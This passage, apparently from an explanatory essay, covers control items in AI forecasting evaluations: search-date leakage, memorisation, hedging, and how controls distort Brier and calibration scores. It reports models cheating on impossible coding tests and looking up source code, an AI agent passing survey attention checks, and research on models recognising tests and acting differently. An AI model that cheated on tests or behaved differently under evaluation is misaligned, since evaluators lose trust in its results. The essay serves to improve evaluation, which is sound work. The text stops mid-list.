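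The check does not catch a broken test file, since everything fails it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 66 of 348 contradictory ones because their test files did not work properly. Leaving such tasks in probably makes the measured cheating rate too low, because even a model willing to cheat may be unable to pass them. An evaluator can find them by checking whether the correct solution still passes all the unchanged tests.

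Newer models still pass impossible tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports pass rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the LiveCodeBench tasks. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of a safety report by Anthropic (2026), Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt warned against cheating.

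Without a ceiling, it can be hard to tell how much cheating has inflated a score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* describes how METR, an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of the tasks the OpenAI model could complete. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considers none of the figures reliable.

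### Leaks that a private coin toss cannot reveal

A control item can detect a leak only if the leak includes the control's answer. If the evaluator tosses a coin in private and stores the result where no model can read it, every model will guess the result at chance, even one that has the answers to all the substantive items. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs. When models had internet access, AI judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models. Most of this cheating was looking up the original source code. A private coin toss would not have detected these lookups, because its result is not on the internet.

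The same problem affects backtests, which ask a model to forecast events that have already happened using only information from before a chosen date. Backtests save months of waiting, but the search tool has to hide everything published after that date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether the date filters of two search engines do this. They collected about 100 pages for each of roughly 390 questions and had an AI model look for information from after the chosen date.

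| Share of questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence about the outcome from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

They then asked an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to forecast 93 events for which Google had returned the answer. When it saw only pages without leaks, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without search (0.244). When it saw pages with strong leaks, its score improved to 0.108. Almost all of its apparent skill therefore came from leakage, and it would still have predicted private coin tosses no better than chance.

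### What a control on the same route would need

To test whether a search tool leaks answers, a control needs a random outcome that became public after the forecast date, such as a past lottery draw. The evaluator could ask which of 50 balls was drawn first and set the search cutoff to the day before the draw. A model with no access to the results would have a probability of 0.0006 of getting four or more of 20 such questions right.

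The evaluator should first run these questions without the date filter. If the model does not find the winning numbers even then, perhaps because it does not search, the control cannot show whether the filter works. Running the questions with search turned off would show whether the model can produce the numbers from its training data.

Lottery questions would share some of the routes that El Lahib and colleagues identified, but not all:

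- Websites update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023, although the cutoff was in 2021. A page of lottery results could leak in the same way.
- Old articles display new links. A 2016 article carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023. A lottery website may similarly show the latest numbers beside an old story.
- Pages give wrong dates. One page claimed a last update in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A lottery page could have the same fault.
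- Missing news can reveal an answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which suggested the answer to a question about a war by 2024. A lottery draw always produces a result, so it has no equivalent.

Lottery results get less coverage than elections or wars, so they are less likely to leak. A model that does no better than chance on the lottery may therefore still have seen leaked news about the substantive questions. The evaluator could use more widely reported draws, such as those that assign teams to groups in a sports tournament, if the rules are simple enough to calculate the probabilities.

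Evaluators can also check the substantive questions directly by inspecting the search results for leaks. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combined a date filter with an AI model that removes later information, and an audit found leaks in 1.37% of the remaining results. Their forecasters could see up to 20 results per question, so if leaks were independent, about 24% of attempts that used all 20 would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share. Many leaks also do not reveal the answer.

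Automatic leak detectors also make mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. A hand check of 502 search records showed that the detector had found 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean records.

### Leaks through memory and the choice of questions

A model's training data can also contain the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for that data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the date does not guarantee that the model has no later information. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents when the prompt told it that its cutoff was later. It might have guessed the date, because people were already discussing the meeting in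 October.

A lottery draw from the same month would remove that doubt, since nobody could have predicted the numbers. But a model may remember a presidential meeting and not a lottery result, so a wrong answer would not show that it lacks knowledge of later events.

Without a known ceiling, memory is hard to separate from skill. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models about 568 past events and flagged a question as a likely leak if all three answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. This rule flagged 27.1% of the questions. With those questions removed, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242.

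Some of those questions may have been easy. Human forecasters, who answered them before the outcomes were known, also scored worse without the flagged questions, going from 0.084 to 0.100. Removing a model's best answers worsens its score whether or not they were leaked. A long run of confident, correct answers about a fair coin, by contrast, cannot come from skill.

Random draws cannot detect leaks that come from the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using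 only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

Questions about events that have not yet happened avoid all these leaks. Alur and colleagues therefore also tested their system on open prediction markets, where people were still betting on the outcomes, and the results supported their backtests. Evaluators who cannot wait for a full set of live questions can check their backtests against a smaller set.

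## How models can pass controls without sound judgment

A model that has never seen an answer key can still pass every control item and judge real questions badly. Sometimes the cause is ordinary overfitting, in which the model's training, or the developer's choice between versions, has fitted it to questions like the controls without anyone meaning to deceive the evaluator. In deliberate gaming, a developer trains a model to pass a particular test, or a model recognizes a test and changes its answers. The two problems need different remedies because new items expose a model that has memorized old ones, but a model that recognizes tests may recognize the new items too.

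### A survey agent that passed the attention checks

Survey research offers the clearest example of an AI system passing checks built for another purpose. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave an AI agent 20 attention checks from the research literature, 300 times each. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

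Researchers designed most of these checks to catch simple bots and people who don't read the questions. The agent read every question, so it passed, but its answers were worthless as evidence of what people think.

Critics dispute how much this matters for real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that monitors its members over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the result. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform. The psychologist Justin Sulik adds, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that an attack can be possible without being common.

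Checks can work when they target the specific fault they are meant to detect. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* describes tests designed to tell AI agents from people. Of the people who took them in person, 2.4% failed, compared with 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms.

A pass is therefore evidence only about the faults that a check can detect.

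### Recognizing a familiar puzzle

A model can answer a well-known probability puzzle by remembering the solution. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight developers, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard textbook problems but only 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best result on the counterintuitive problems was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning. An evaluator who used only the textbook problems as controls would have passed nearly every model.

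The counterintuitive problems may simply be harder, so that gap does not prove that the models relied on memory. Avena and colleagues provide better evidence by rewriting famous paradoxes as different stories with the same structure. The models were almost perfect on nearly all the originals, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten versions.

One of the rewritten problems changes the Monty Hall puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both remaining doors do. The opened door reveals the ordinary sheep, and the contestant may switch.

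If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had two sheep to choose from and would reveal the ordinary one half the time. The golden sheep is therefore behind the contestant's door with probability

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3,

and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is correct in the famous version.

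Changing a well-known problem so that its answer also changes makes reliance on memory easy to see. If an evaluator asks how likely the golden sheep is to be behind the contestant's door, a model that reproduces the famous Monty Hall solution will answer 1/3 instead of 2/3. An ordinary disguise leaves the answer unchanged, so it reveals memorization only through a drop in accuracy over many items.

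Some of the stronger models named the original puzzle despite the new story that disguised it, so the measured drop probably understates how much they relied on memory. The problems and their solutions are now public in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), so later models may have trained on them, which would make the disguises less effective. Newer models may also do better on both the original and disguised versions, so an evaluator should measure the drop on the model being tested instead of assuming it is 20%.

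### Calculating stated odds

A model can also pass by calculating the answer correctly instead of remembering it. This is a real ability, but only a small part of judging a political question.

Suppose a control item states that a candidate leads by 3 points in the polls, and that the error in the lead is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate wins unless the polls overstate the lead by more than 3 points, so the probability of winning is the share of a normal distribution that lies below 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.77. A capable model should get this right.

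In a real election, the model isn't given the 4-point typical error. It has to estimate one by judging which past elections are comparable, whether this year's polls share a fault, and how much could change before the vote. With an estimate of 2 points, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.93, and with 6 points it gives 0.69. Three models with estimates of 2, 4 and 6 points would all pass the control.

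Real questions also come with other people's opinions, which most controls leave out. Avena and colleagues added wrong answers, presented as the user's own view, to their counterintuitive problems. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% relative to the original score, and a wrong answer with mistaken reasoning written by another model reduced it by 34%. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

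A model that passes plainly worded controls may still defer to a confident commentator on a political question. If the substantive prompts contain arguments, the evaluator can add a mistaken argument to a few controls. The correct probability stays the same if the item states the whole random process and the argument adds no facts.

Test items that state all the odds cannot show that a model chooses good assumptions. Simulated worlds with hidden rules come closer to showing this, but an invented credit market follows different rules from an election. The best test of political judgment is a set of political questions whose outcomes eventually become known.

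### Training on probability tasks

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the controls. This makes a pass less informative if the model improves on those tasks but not on other tasks that require judgment.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open models to produce random numbers from stated distributions. The training covered 24 types of distribution, and the test included 12 others. On those 12 types, the distance between the models' numbers and the correct distribution typically fell by a factor of two to four.

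Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. When asked repeatedly for a random city or animal, for example, eight of the 12 models gave a significantly wider variety of answers. With one of the two training methods, the share of distinct answers from Gemma-3-27B rose from 5.8% to 40.1%. When asked to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions, most models came closer to an even spread, but with one training method, seven of them also wrote fewer usable questions.

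The training also substantially lowered scores on grade-school arithmetic problems. The models would therefore have improved greatly on a control that required random draws, even though they had become worse at arithmetic.

"Calibration" here means that random outputs follow the requested distribution. Baldelli and colleagues did not test whether the models stated better probabilities or made better forecasts, so their results do not show that such training improves judgment. The results of Arabi and colleagues do not show this either, although their training reduced the error in random draws even on a task it had not included.

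Training a model on forecasting can improve its forecasts on new questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a model whose forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated after it was trained on the outcomes of real events. The gains held on 293 independently written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A developer who trains on probability tasks is therefore not necessarily cheating. The model may have improved, and the evaluator needs to find out where.

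Testing a model on controls in a style that its training probably didn't cover can help reveal whether it passes without sound judgment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes an earlier experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat evaluations, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Similarly, controls written as short exam questions could miss poor probability judgment in other settings.

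The reasoning setting can also hide a problem. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that included a varying share of harmful answers. With reasoning on, the model's behavior hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This experiment was about harmful behavior, not probabilities, but the controls should still run with the same reasoning setting as the substantive items, since doing so takes little effort.

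### Choosing the version that passes

A developer can overfit to controls without training on them. Developers make many versions of a model and release one. If they use the evaluator's controls to choose that version, it may have passed by luck.

Take a rule that allows one miss in 20 controls, and a model with a fault that spoils a quarter of its answers. Such a model passes only 2.4% of the time. If a developer tests 30 versions that all have this fault, and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

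1 − (1 − 0.024)³⁰ = 0.52.

On 20 new controls, this version would again have only a 2.4% chance of passing, though the developer may sincerely believe it is better. The evaluator should therefore test the chosen version on items that weren't used to choose it. The evaluator should also ask how many versions the developer tried, and whether the developer saw how those versions scored on the controls.

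Selection becomes deliberate gaming if the developer knows that a version is faulty and submits it anyway because it passed. The evaluator usually can't tell from the scores whether the developer knew, but new items expose the faulty version either way.

### Hedging

A model that always answers 0.5 passes every fair-coin item. But on four items with correct probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, its errors are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3.

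Partial hedging is harder to notice. On items with correct probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, a model that moves every answer halfway toward 0.5 would give 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, with an average error of 0.15. An evaluator can measure this by fitting a line to the model's answers plotted against the correct probabilities. The slope is 1 for a perfect model, 0.5 for this one, and 0 for one that gives the same answer to everything.

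When the controls concern rare events, a model that hedges can have a small average error but still fail most items under a rule based on odds. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.13, and the model always answers 0.05. Its average error is only 0.04, but if its odds must be within a factor of two of the correct odds, it passes only the item at 0.04.

The model may also hedge only when a question is difficult. It may pass the controls by correctly answering 0.1 and 0.9 on questions about marbles, and still put every election between 0.4 and 0.6. The narrow range of election answers suggests hedging, although it could be right if all the elections are close. Enough outcomes can show which is true. For example, if the candidates whom the model puts at 0.6 win 85% of the time, it is hedging.

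Hedging can be unintentional, for example if training taught the model to avoid strong claims. But a developer who knows that all the controls are coin flips can easily game them by instructing the model to answer 0.5 when in doubt.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, has become a major concern in safety research because test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests.

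Models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of interactions, some from evaluations and some from real use, and measured how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

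Models also mention without prompting that they may be being tested, especially when a question looks like an exam. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question. It did so in 34.5% to 44.5% of cases on three exam-style benchmarks, compared with 7.5% for ordinary chats. Most probability controls look more like exam questions than ordinary chats.

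A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from ordinary prompts using the internal activity of all six open models they studied, although at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness.

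Some of this apparent recognition is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and the best scored 71.4% on the measure that Li and colleagues used. In another set of prompts, benchmark-style and casual wording each appeared in both test and real-use contexts. The best score on those prompts was 62.2%, and several models that had seemed able to recognize tests did no better than chance.

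### Does recognizing a test change the answers?

Recognizing a test often changes behavior only a little. Nayan and colleagues added different introductions to 200 harmful requests and gave them to 35 models. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant change in how often a model complied. Telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%, so believing the request was a test can't fully explain the drop.

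Kaplan likewise found no sign that the most test-like questions gave different results from the others, but could not rule out a difference. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one study of open reasoning models found that adding or removing statements about being tested in the models' reasoning changed their answers little or not at all. In another experiment, though, similar changes altered how often a model took covert actions, so the effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

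Nearly all this research concerns safety, where a model might have something to gain from behaving well during a test. A model has no obvious reason to misstate the chance of heads, whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested. The more likely problem is that it works carefully through an obvious puzzle but answers a question about a company with a quick guess. Comparing the length of its reasoning on the two kinds of item would give a rough indication of whether its effort differs.

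### Would a coin toss give the test away?

An odd control item might also reveal that the questions around it are part of a test. No published study appears to have tested whether a coin-toss question has this effect in a set of forecasting questions. Li and colleagues recount the nearest precedent, an anecdote about Claude 3 Opus. During a test of its ability to find information in a long text, the model suggested that an out-of-place sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

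The risk that a control item will reveal the test arises only when items share a context, and it probably depends on what surrounds the item. A coin toss would reveal little in a list of 50 forecasting questions that all require a number between 0 and 1, because the list already looks like a test. It would be much stranger in the middle of a loan application that an agent is processing for a bank. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this view. In its tests of AI agents, awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked.

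To find out whether a coin toss in the prompt changes a model's other answers, an evaluator can ask the same substantive questions in prompts that also contain a coin toss, a control in natural language, or neither, and compare the answers. The evaluator can also ask the model afterward, in a copy of the conversation, whether it was a test. This would show whether the coin toss makes a test easier to recognize, but not whether the model thought it was being tested while it answered.

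### What the defenses fix and what they cost

Fresh, private items are the best defense against memorized puzzles and against developers who use old controls to select model versions. The items need a new structure as well as new numbers, as in the golden-sheep puzzle, because a model that has learned the method for one drawer of socks can apply it to any other. An evaluator who sends items to a company's servers should assume that the company could keep a copy, and should replace them before testing that company's next model. A model that calculates well but judges badly can still pass fresh items.

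Varying the probabilities of control items exposes hedging and takes almost no extra effort. The probabilities should include both round values and ones that a model is unlikely to give by habit, such as 0.37.

Natural wording makes controls look less like exam questions, but it can make the correct probability uncertain. Suppose an evaluator replaces a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones with a clinic where Dr. Ahmed has seven of the afternoon's ten appointments and Dr. Bell has three. The probability that a particular patient sees Dr. Ahmed is 0.7 only if the clinic assigns patients at random. In a real clinic, patients may ask for a doctor they know, so a model that answers 0.6 is not clearly wrong. Adding that a computer assigns patients at random restores the exact answer, but the item then looks like an exam question again.

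Disguising an item can also change its difficulty. Avena and colleagues left one rewritten paradox out of their comparison because the new version required more thought than the original. Evaluators should therefore recheck both the answer and the text after every rewrite. If natural wording conflicts with an exact probability, they should keep the probability exact, because a control isn't useful if its correct answer is in doubt.

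Matched pairs protect against several of these problems at once. The two items in a pair differ only in whether they contain useful evidence. For example, a model has to estimate the probability that a parcel with a blue label came from a company's northern warehouse. That warehouse ships 30% of the company's parcels, and the southern warehouse ships the rest. The northern warehouse puts blue labels on 80% of its parcels. In one item, the southern warehouse puts them on 20%. In the other, it also puts them on 80%, so the color of the label is not evidence of where a parcel came from.

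| How the model answers | Southern warehouse uses blue on 20% | Southern warehouse uses blue on 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Ignores the label | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Repeats the northern warehouse's 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The correct answer to the version with useful evidence is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63. The two versions have the same style and length, so even if a model can tell that both come from a test, that is unlikely to explain the difference between its answers. But a model that applies Bayes' rule will still pass without showing any judgment about real evidence.

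Evaluators can use the same method on the substantive questions, where it tests more than arithmetic. For a question about whether a company will default, one version could add that its largest customer has canceled a contract, and another that its annual meeting has moved from Tuesday to Wednesday. Nobody knows the correct probability of default, but the canceled contract should normally raise the model's answer, while the new meeting date should not move it by more than it varies between repeated runs. If a model passes all the controls but changes its answer as much for the meeting date as for the canceled contract, its judgment is poor on the kind of question the evaluator wants to ask.

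## How controls change overall scores and how to report them

Perfectly answered controls not only change the average Brier score but can also shrink or reverse the differences between models. Suppose two models have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.20 on 200 substantive items. The evaluator adds 50 fair-coin questions, and both models correctly answer 0.5 to all of them. Each of these answers scores 0.25 however the coin lands, so the overall scores become

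(200 × 0.15 + 50 × 0.25) / 250 = 0.17 and (200 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.25) / 250 = 0.21.

The gap has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.04, although neither model's forecasts have changed. If controls make up a share w of the items and both models answer them equally well, adding them multiplies the gap by 1 − w.

Adding the coins also lowers measures of skill. A common one is 1 − score/0.25, the fraction by which a forecaster reduces the loss from always answering 0.5. With the coins, the better model's skill falls from 0.40 to 0.32 and the other's from 0.20 to 0.16. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used this measure in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to compare superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) with GPT-4.5, then the best model on their benchmark. The superforecasters scored 0.081, a skill of 68%, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, a skill of 60%. If a fifth of the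 questions had been coin tosses, those skills would have been 54% and 48%.

Dilution does not make the gap less statistically significant if the evaluator treats the two groups of items separately. Suppose the difference between the models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 across substantive items. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.20/√200 = 0.014, and the gap of 0.05 is 3.5 standard errors. The difference is always zero on the coins, so including them multiplies both the gap and its standard error by 0.8. The diluted gap of 0.04 is still 3.5 standard errors.

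This calculation is paired, meaning it compares the two models on each question before averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing such paired differences with their standard errors. An unpaired calculation doesn't account for the same questions tending to be hard for both models. If the two models' scores have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25, the unpaired standard error is 0.023, and the original gap is only 2.2 standard errors. Averaging repeated answers also reduces the standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%.

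Dilution causes harm when people compare the gap between two models' scores with a fixed threshold. A bank that switches models only for an improvement of at least 0.05 would switch based on the substantive scores but not the diluted ones.

### When the worse model comes out ahead

If two models face different shares of controls, the ranking can reverse. Suppose coins make up 40% of the items for a model that scores 0.15 on substantive items, and 5% for a model that scores 0.18. The overall scores are

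0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19 and 0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.1835.

A better model could look worse than a weaker one if an evaluator added controls between two rounds of testing and then published both rounds in one table.

Identical tests can also produce a reversal if one model fails the controls. Suppose coins make up 20% of the items for both models, and a fault in the response format makes the better forecasting model answer 0.9 to each coin. Its expected loss on the coins is 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41, so its overall score is 0.202. The other model answers the coins correctly and scores 0.194. The fault is worth knowing about, but the average doesn't show whether the first model did poorly on the forecasts or the coins.

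A changing mix of questions has already moved published scores on ForecastBench, the benchmark that Bastani and colleagues maintain. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' published index on prediction-market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The index depends on how accurate market prices are across all the market questions, and the average error of those prices rose by 36.9% as the pool of questions changed.

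### What coins do to the three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score splits into three parts. Resin's work on image classifiers used this split to separate calibration from discrimination, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, credits it to Murphy (1973). Let F be the stated probability and Y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let R be the share of items with the same F whose event happens, and let ȳ be that share across all items.

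The error F − Y equals (F − R) + (R − Y). Squaring this and averaging gives

average of (F − Y)² = average of (F − R)² + average of (R − Y)².

The cross term disappears because R − Y averages zero among items with the same F. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) then applies the law of total variance. The total variance of the outcomes, ȳ(1 − ȳ), is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so

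average of (R − Y)² = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − average of (R − ȳ)².

Putting the two together gives

Brier score = average of (F − R)² − average of (R − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term measures miscalibration and is called reliability, although a higher value means worse calibration. The second measures discrimination and is called resolution. The third, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

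Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 items and 0.1 to another 50. Half the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25. Resolution is 0.4² = 0.16, reliability is 0, and the Brier score is 0.09. The table shows how the scores change when the evaluator adds 100 controls and the model answers each one with the exact probability.

| Items | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
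|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 substantive items | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| With 100 fair coins | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| With 100 controls at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| With 50 controls at 0.01 and 50 at 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The coin-flip controls halve the resolution, which makes the model look worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The controls at 0.1 lower the base rate from 0.5 to 0.3, which changes the resolution and uncertainty terms of the Brier score but leaves the score itself unchanged. The nearly certain controls make the model look better than it is.

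Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Bröcker (2008) showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score can be split in a similar way. Under log loss, the 100 coins would raise the model's score from 0.325 to 0.509.

Resolution also does not show whether a faulty response format has reversed a model's answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. If the model in the table always gave the probability of the opposite event, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its reliability term would rise to 0.64 and its Brier score to 0.73.

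### How controls create false skill

Nearly certain controls can inflate an overall skill score, a problem long known in weather forecasting. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where the weather is unpredictable, but one island is usually warmer than the other. The best possible forecast is each island's usual chance of a warm day. Repeating that chance should count as no skill, but the usual formula compares the forecasts with the average for both islands. If the chances are 84% and 16%, a forecaster who repeats them has a Brier score of 0.134. Always forecasting the combined base rate of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.46.

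Controls with varied probabilities can do the same for an AI model. Siegert gives an artificial example of a forecaster facing six equally common kinds of event, with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.10. The forecaster gives the correct probability for the first five kinds but gives the sixth a probability of 1. This one mistake produces a reliability term of 0.034, which is larger than the resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who always says 0.30.

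Adding an equal number of controls with certain answers, half of them 0 and half 1, lowers the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.107 if the forecaster gets them all right. Always forecasting the new base rate of 0.40 would score 0.24, so a forecaster who did worse than the base rate on the original items now appears to remove 55% of the loss.

Hamill and Juras warn that pooling also hides real differences, because very different base rates make good and mediocre forecasters alike look nearly perfect.

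### Calibration error in separate and shared bins

Expected calibration error shrinks when controls are added, too. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.10 in every bin of the 200 substantive items, so its calibration error is 0.10. The 50 coins fill a bin of their own, where the model's answer matches the known probability exactly. The overall error is then

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

If the evaluator tosses the coins instead of using the known probability, chance adds error back. With 50 tosses, the share of heads differs from 0.5 by about 0.056 on average, which brings the expected total to about 0.09. The two distortions partly cancel, but this doesn't make the total a better measure of the model's forecasts.

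Controls can hide poor calibration on substantive items when both fall in the same bin of a calibration chart, which plots stated probabilities against how often the events happened. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 for each of 50 substantive items, and only 30 of the events happen, a gap of 0.20. The evaluator adds 50 controls with a true probability of 0.8. The model correctly answers 0.8 for each, and 40 of those events happen. In the combined bin, 70 of 100 events happened, so the chart shows a gap of only 0.10.

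Expected calibration error weights each bin by its number of items, so putting the controls in a shared bin lowers it no more than giving them their own bin would. The reliability term falls further in a shared bin because it squares the gap. The bin's contribution to the sum drops from 50 × 0.2² = 2 to 100 × 0.1² = 1.

Controls that the model gets wrong can hide the gap completely. If the model had also said 0.8 for 50 controls whose correct probability was 1, the bin would contain 80 events out of 100 and look perfectly calibrated. This could realistically happen because the direction of a model's errors can change with the question. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev was underconfident about support tickets and phishing emails but overconfident when classifying the intent of requests to an AI assistant.

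### How much error chance alone would produce

A calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be for a perfectly calibrated model. Sharma and colleagues estimate this noise floor by simulation. They keep the model's stated confidences, draw new outcomes as if each confidence were the true probability, and calculate the calibration error. The floor is the average error over 200 such draws.

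With 500 items, the floors ranged from 0.002 for questions that a model answered with near certainty to 0.049 for questions where it spread its probability widely. An error of 0.05 would therefore be ordinary noise where the floor is highest, but 25 times the floor where it is lowest. Sharma and colleagues report the ratio of the error to the floor, which averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance. Jev's ratio on ticket priority was 2.2.

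Some controls lower the overall calibration error without changing its ratio to the floor. Suppose the 200 substantive items have a calibration error of 0.10 and a floor of 0.05. Adding 50 controls with certain answers, in bins of their own, lowers these to 0.08 and 0.04, so the ratio is still 2. If the 50 controls are coin tosses instead, their random outcomes add noise to both figures. The error is then about 0.091 and the floor about 0.051, so the ratio falls to about 1.8.

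The ratio also depends on the number of items. Four times as many items would roughly halve the floor, so a model with the same real miscalibration would have a higher ratio. An evaluator should publish the error and the floor along with the ratio, and compare ratios only between tests of similar size.

Other measures of calibration also have noise floors. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, the standard formula overstated the reliability term by about 9% on average, and a correction removed only part of this bias. Dai and colleagues measured multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. In their peer-review and credit worlds, even the exact probabilities had a measured error above zero.

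### Comparing calibration between models of different accuracy

Besides controls, the mix of right and wrong answers also affects a calibration score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this effect of accuracy for models that state their confidence in their own answers. Suppose two models are 90% confident in every answer, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express the same confidence. Across 40 comparisons between open models, larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in calibration error (a correlation of magnitude 0.67).

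Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- Reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
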